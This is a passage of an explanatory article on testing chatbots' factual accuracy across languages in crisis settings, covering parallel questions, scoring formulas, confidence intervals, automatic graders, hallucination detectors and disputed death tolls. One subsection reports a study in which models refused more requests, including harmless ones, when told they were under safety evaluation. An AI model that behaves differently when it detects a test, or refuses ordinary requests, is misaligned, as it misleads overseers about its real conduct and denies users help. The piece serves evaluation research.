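Together they make up the 24 points. In this example, even a model that handled Arabic as well as it handled English would still do much worse on the Arabic-speaking towns.

The language gap doesn't depend on which set is harder, because both languages get the same questions. Translating in both directions also reduces the effect of translation errors. Bad translations lower the English score in the first row and the Arabic score in the second, so if the damage is about equal, it cancels out in the average. The 15-point regional gap, however, could exist because the questions about Arabic-speaking towns were harder. Question writers can reduce this problem by including the same number of questions on each topic, such as deaths or roads, in both sets, and by timing how long a person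 with a search engine needs to answer each question.

Hupkes and Bogoychev measure how accurately models answer local questions in the local language and in English, and call the difference the "mother tongue effect". Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate of the 11 models they tested, scored an average of 6 points higher in the local language. The models, which date from 2024, tended to recall local facts better in the local language, even though their English was generally stronger. The comparison can also show why a score is low. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages when models answered its questions in Bengali, but 4th when they answered the same questions in English. The questions were evidently not very hard, so the low score was more likely caused by the models' weak Bengali.

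Models also scored very differently on local questions than on questions translated from English. GPT-4o scored between 14 points lower and 22 points higher on the translated questions, depending on the language. The ranking of the models was the same on both sets. A translated test can therefore help an aid agency choose between models, but it does not reliably show in which languages the chosen model is safe to use.

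Machine translation is cheaper than human translation, but it lowered every model's average score. In the worst cases, a model's score in a language fell by more than 20 points.

### Scoring the same answers in different ways

Suppose a chatbot answers the same 100 questions about the district around Qasr Halim in Arabic and in French. Counting evasions as refusals, it gives these answers:

| Number of answers | Arabic | French |
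|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong but harmless | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong and dangerous | 2 | 6 |
| Refused (R) | 20 | 2 |
| All questions (N) | 100 | 100 |

W, the total number of wrong answers, is 10 in Arabic and 20 in French. The chatbot uses strong wording in 40 of its Arabic answers and 60 of its French ones, and 6 of these are wrong in each language. For the harm score, suppose a refusal counts as 1, a harmless error as 2 and a dangerous error as 10.

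| Measure | Formula | Arabic | French | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C ÷ N | 70% | 78% | French |
| Refusal rate | R ÷ N | 20% | 2% | French |
| Accuracy among answered questions | C ÷ (C + W) | 87.5% | 79.6% | Arabic |
| Overconfidence rate | wrong strongly worded answers ÷ all strongly worded answers | 15% | 10% | French |
| Harm score | (refusals + 2 × harmless errors + 10 × dangerous errors) ÷ N | 0.56 | 0.90 | Arabic |

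French has higher accuracy but three times as many dangerous errors. Which language has the lower harm score depends on the weights. If a refusal counted as 3 instead of 1, perhaps because the phone lines were down and Salma had nobody else to ask, the harm scores would be 0.96 in Arabic and 0.94 in French. Researchers should therefore publish their weights and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

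Two more measures compare the languages directly. The accuracy gap is accuracy in French minus accuracy in Arabic, here 8 points. Agreement between languages is the share of questions that get the same answer in both:

agreement = questions with the same answer in both languages ÷ N

If the chatbot answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly in both languages and gives the same wrong answer on 4, agreement is 64%. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev leave out shared errors and divide the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one. Here, that is 60 ÷ 88, or 68%. The 8-point accuracy gap between the languages doesn't show that the chatbot gets 28 questions right in only one of them. Even the best models in *MultiLoKo* reached only 46% on this measure between English and the local language.

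The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. In *MSQA*, GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% of questions correctly and 43.2% wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% correctly and 21.7% wrongly, and gave no definite answer to the rest. GPT-5.5 is therefore more accurate across all questions, but Claude is more accurate on the questions each model answered, by 64.5% to 56.1%.

*MSQA* ranks models by an F score that combines the two:

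F = 2 × accuracy × accuracy among answered questions ÷ (accuracy + accuracy among answered questions)

GPT-5.5 scores 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 49.0. Combined scores like these are convenient for ranking models, but they hide what a user would experience. Claude's F score is 58 in English and 11 in Chinese. The score alone doesn't show whether Claude declined most of the Chinese questions or answered them wrongly.

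Researchers can measure confidence by asking a model for a number instead of judging its wording. When the models in *MSQA* reported more than 90% confidence, most of them were right only 20–50% of the time. Counting those answers as strongly worded gives these models an overconfidence rate of 50–80%. However, people rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so wording is the better guide to what misleads them.

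### Seven questions or 350

A score on a sample of questions is only an estimate of how a chatbot would do on all questions of that kind. Researchers usually show the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it includes the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. For small samples, a good method is to add two correct and two wrong answers and then calculate

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

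where *p* is the new share of correct answers and *n* is the new number of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on this method.

The Policy Genome audit asked seven questions per language. If a chatbot gets six of seven right, *p* is 8 ÷ 11, and the interval runs from 46% to 99%. The chatbot could be almost perfect or wrong about half the time. Suzgun and colleagues asked 350 questions per language. A score of 300 out of 350 is also 86%, but the interval is only 82% to 89%.

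Seven questions can still reveal an extreme difference, like the one between Alice's Russian and English answers, but not a gap of ten points.

Comparing two languages adds uncertainty, because both scores are estimates. Parallel questions reduce it. Suppose a chatbot gets 300 of 350 questions right in English and 290 in Arabic, a gap of 2.9 points. If each language had its own questions, the margin of error would be about 5.4 points. If the questions are the same, only those with different results matter. With 20 right only in English and 10 right only in Arabic, the margin shrinks to 3.1 points:

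1.96 × √(20 + 10 − (20 − 10)² ÷ 350) ÷ 350 = 3.1%

Even then, the gap could be due to chance.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. In a live test, several may come from the same article, and a chatbot that fails to find the article will miss them all. The real uncertainty is then larger than calculated.

Asking each question several times shows how much the answers vary, but it can't replace asking more questions. Seven questions asked 50 times each give 350 answers about only seven facts. In *MSQA*, a model's total score typically varied by less than one point from run to run, while the confidence interval was about ±2.5 points. The total can also stay stable while individual answers change, because a wrong answer to one question may be offset by a correct answer to another.

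*MSQA* measures that instability by counting the questions a model gets right at least once in up to 32 attempts, and those it gets right every time. The second number matters more when someone asks for a road out of a town under fire. Piratla and colleagues combined ten answers to find out why models miss facts, but a test of the answers people read should score each one separately, since Salma will probably ask only once.

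### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading hundreds of answers in each language is slow, so researchers often have a language model compare each answer with the correct one. Few have studied how well this works outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on automatic graders in a large archive of language research, but only 33 used one to evaluate answers or other text in multilingual or low-resource settings. In many of these, researchers relied on a single grader and trusted it too much. According to the survey, automatic grading often overestimates performance in low-resource languages.

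In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models grade parallel versions of correct answers in 25 languages. A consistent grader should give an answer the same mark in every language. The models' agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), with the worst results in low-resource languages.

The agreement scores make the graders look worse than they were. All the answers were correct, so a good grader would have marked nearly all of them correct, but the scale gives low scores when almost every mark is the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers but scored 0.14 for agreement. The models used as graders are also old. In *MSQA*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 98% of 600 short answers in nine languages, with a low of 95.5% in Malay. However, grading a short answer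 against a known fact is fairly easy, and none of the nine languages has as little available text as Tigrinya.

Simple scoring programs make mistakes too. *MultiLoKo* counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% in English because it kept adding words around its answers. Taken at face value, that score would mean that Claude knew local facts far better in the local languages than in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore excluded Claude from their comparisons between languages.

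If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader marks as correct, and *t* the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. The grader will then mark this share of all answers as correct:

marked correct = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *a* gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

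*a* = (marked correct + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 80% in English and 60% in Arabic. The grader correctly identifies 98% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones in English, but only 90% and 70% in Arabic. It will mark 79% of the English answers and 66% of the Arabic ones as correct, so the measured gap will be 13 points instead of 20. The formula recovers the true accuracy in both languages.

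To find *s* and *t*, people have to grade a sample themselves. If they graded 200 answers, half of them correct, the method of Lee and colleagues would still give an interval about 17 points wide for a grader as weak as the Arabic one in this example. The interval would be that wide even if the grader marked an unlimited number of other answers. Each language needs its own sample because the grader's errors differ by language. Each chatbot may need one too, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one sample to several models without justification.

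### Correcting a detector of false statements

A long answer can contain both true and false statements. Researchers estimate how much of it is false using detectors, which are programs that mark suspicious words. A detector's precision is the share of marked words that are false. Its recall is the share of false words that it marks.

The correction for its errors follows from these definitions and comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025).

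1. If the detector marks *D* words, then precision × *D* of them are really false.
2. If the text has *F* false words in total, the detector has found recall × *F* of them.
3. Both expressions count the same words, so precision × *D* = recall × *F*, and therefore *F* = precision × *D* ÷ recall.

Dividing both sides by the total number of words gives the rate:

true rate = precision × detected rate ÷ recall

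Suppose the detector marks 8% of the words in both Arabic and German. The table uses the precision and recall that ul Islam and colleagues measured, first against human labels and then against GPT-4's.

| Labels | Language | Precision | Recall | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Arabic | 74% | 53% | 11% |
| Human | German | 58% | 74% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 93% | 75% | 10% |
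| GPT-4 | German | 92% | 88% | 8% |

The detector marked the same share of words as false in Arabic and German. With human labels, Arabic has almost twice as many false words as German, but most of this difference disappears with GPT-4's labels.

Ul Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five of their 30 languages. For the rest, GPT-4 wrote the texts, inserted errors and marked where they were. The researchers defend using GPT-4's labels by showing that estimates based on the two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.83 across five languages and three models. Highly correlated estimates rise and fall together, but they can still be too high in one language and too low in another.

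The method was applied to 11 small open models, which answered more than 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles. The models' average error rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Among the languages, Sindhi had the lowest rate (5.8%) and Hebrew the highest (16.8%), and the amount of digital text in a language made no clear difference. The Hebrew figure depends heavily on a correction for errors the detector misses. The detector found only a third of the errors inserted in Hebrew text, so the formula multiplies the detected rate by about 2.5. Without the correction, the rates would have been much closer, at roughly 7% for Hebrew and 5% for Sindhi.

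The formula also assumes that precision is the same in the test texts and in ordinary answers, which is doubtful because GPT-4 was used to fill the test texts with errors. Suppose a detector finds 60% of false words and wrongly marks 2% of true ones. In a text where 20% of the words are false, its precision is 88%. In ordinary answers where 5% are false, it marks 4.9% of the words, and its precision is only 61%. Using the 88% would give an estimate of 7.2% false words instead of 5%. Some overestimation of this kind is therefore likely. The method of Lee and colleagues avoids it as long as the detector's 60% and 2% rates are the same in both kinds of text.

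Not all of the marked words are false, because the detector also marks opinions and claims that the reference article neither supports nor contradicts. These two categories made up about a third of the passages that people marked.

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) found more errors in smaller languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, and a detector marks anything in the answer that the passage doesn't support. The largest of the five models they tested had at least one marked error in 3% of English answers, 6% of German, 8% of Danish and 19% of Icelandic.

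These rates are uncorrected, and Thoresen and Smart warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. Models also split words in those languages into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The tasks differ too. Thoresen and Smart's models were given the passage, while those tested by ul Islam and colleagues had to answer without one. The two results therefore don't settle whether models make more false statements in smaller languages.

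### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Placing a note before the request that the conversation was a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English.

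The effect on harmless requests is more relevant to crisis information. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only about one point in English. An evaluation that looks like a test could therefore exaggerate the difference in refusals between the Indian languages and English by about three points.

The models learned from the note that they were being tested, so the study doesn't show how often models notice an unannounced test, or whether noticing one affects their accuracy. It also covers only medium-sized models with their reasoning switched off. Still, testers can easily avoid obvious clues by wording questions as residents would, leaving out lists of options and instructions such as "answer with a name only", and spreading the questions over several accounts.

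### What counts as the right death toll?

On 21 September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. In the same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) combined 4,609 reports of losses in a statistical model that estimates how much each source exaggerates or understates them. It estimated that about 31,500 Russian soldiers had died by that date.

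If a test accepted any answer within the uncertainty of such an estimate, a chatbot could be far from the truth and still pass, because the range for the end of the war's first year runs from about 39,000 to 140,000 Russian deaths. The range also depends on the parties to the dispute, since Ukrainian sources supplied 84% of the reports and the model treats each source as unbiased unless the data suggest otherwise.

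Tests of disputed death tolls work better when they grade whether an answer gives a reported count and attributes it to its source, rather than accepting any number within the reported range. In Qasr Halim, the hospital reports 14 dead and the army reports five. A test that accepted anything from 5 to 14 would pass "nine people died", a number nobody has reported. If the test graded attribution, "The hospital has counted 14 dead, while the army says it killed five fighters" would get full marks. "Five people died" would count as wrong because it presents the army's claim as a fact.

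Accepting a range of figures makes more sense when a count is changing by the hour. If a hospital reports 14 deaths at noon and 16 at three, an answer given at half past three could fairly use either number, as long as it states the time of the report. For a large war, experts could list the credible estimates in advance, note what each includes, and accept rounded versions.

### A test for a live crisis

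Suppose researchers want to test four chatbots in Arabic and English for two weeks after the strike on Qasr Halim. Every morning, journalists who know the region write 25 questions from Arabic and English reports published in the past day, and human translators put each question into the other language. Half the questions concern small towns such as Qasr Halim and half concern the capital, so that the results can show a regional gap as well as a language gap. A typical question would be "Is the south road from Qasr Halim open at noon on Wednesday?"

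Before anyone sees the chatbots' answers, experts write down which answers they will accept and when each one stops being correct. Testers then ask the public apps the questions at noon, with web search on, using new accounts that have no saved conversations and all appear to be in the same place. They ask each chatbot every question three times in each language. Two native speakers grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The next day, the testers repeat some of the questions to measure how long a chatbot's answers take to reflect changes such as a road closure.

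| Choice | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dated questions from local sources | The test covers what residents need that day | Writers start again every morning, and difficulty varies from day to day |
| Agreed answers for disputed facts | A chatbot can report both sides without losing marks | Experts have to decide which sources count, and one side may reject their choice |
| Native-speaking experts | They notice misspelled villages, loaded terms and dangerous omissions | They are expensive, hard to find for languages such as Fur, and may be at risk if they live in the war zone |
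| The public product with search on | The test measures what people actually read | Nobody can repeat it exactly later, because the web and the product will have changed |
| Daily repetition | It shows how quickly answers catch up with events | The work grows with every day |
| Results by language | A weak language can't hide behind a strong one | Each result rests on fewer questions and is less certain |

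This plan produces 600 answers a day, or 8,400 in two weeks. If a grader needs two minutes per answer, grading them all once takes 280 hours. At the $14 an hour that ul Islam and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost $3,920, or twice that for two graders. Experts on a war would charge more. The researchers could instead use an automatic grader and check 200 answers per language for each chatbot by hand. People would then grade 1,600 answers instead of 8,400, but the scores would be far less certain if the automatic grader were as weak as the Arabic one above.

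Leaving out English would halve the work, but then the test could not show a language gap. Asking each question once instead of three times would save more work than cutting questions and harm the estimate of average accuracy less, but researchers could no longer tell an unstable answer from a reliable one.

A single average across languages would hide the most useful result, which is how models differ within each language. In *MSQA*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same overall F score, 50.9 and 50.8, but GPT-5.4 leads by 14 points in Korean and DeepSeek leads by 13 in Chinese. An organisation working in one language needs that language's score, with its confidence interval.

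The testers also have a duty to the people in the town. If a chatbot tells residents that a mined road is open, the testers should warn the company and the town council at once. The company may then fix that answer. If it does, later scores will no longer show how the chatbot would have done without the test.

### Who tests this now

Universities and AI companies make most of the large multilingual tests. *MultiLoKo* comes from Meta, and ByteDance researchers helped create *MSQA*, which evaluates models including ByteDance's own. Groups such as NewsGuard and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue test public chatbots on false claims or elections, usually in a few languages at a time. The two-week news test by Suzgun and colleagues is the closest to the plan above, but it used multiple-choice questions and had no parallel versions.

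Government institutes have jointly tested models in several languages, but mainly for safety. In an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, participants from countries including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom tested two open models in ten languages, among them Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and both people and a language model graded the answers. The prompts concerned risks such as privacy violations and help with crimes, so the results measure how well safeguards work across languages, not whether ordinary answers are true.

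Some developers publish results by language. OpenAI has reported scores for several models on MMLU, an exam covering subjects from history to medicine, translated from English into 14 languages. Anthropic has published Claude's scores on a translated version as a percentage of its English score. Both companies' figures include Swahili and Yoruba but not Tigrinya or Pashto. The exam has fixed answers and doesn't require a web search, so a model could score almost as well in Arabic as in English and still miss the council's notice about the south road.
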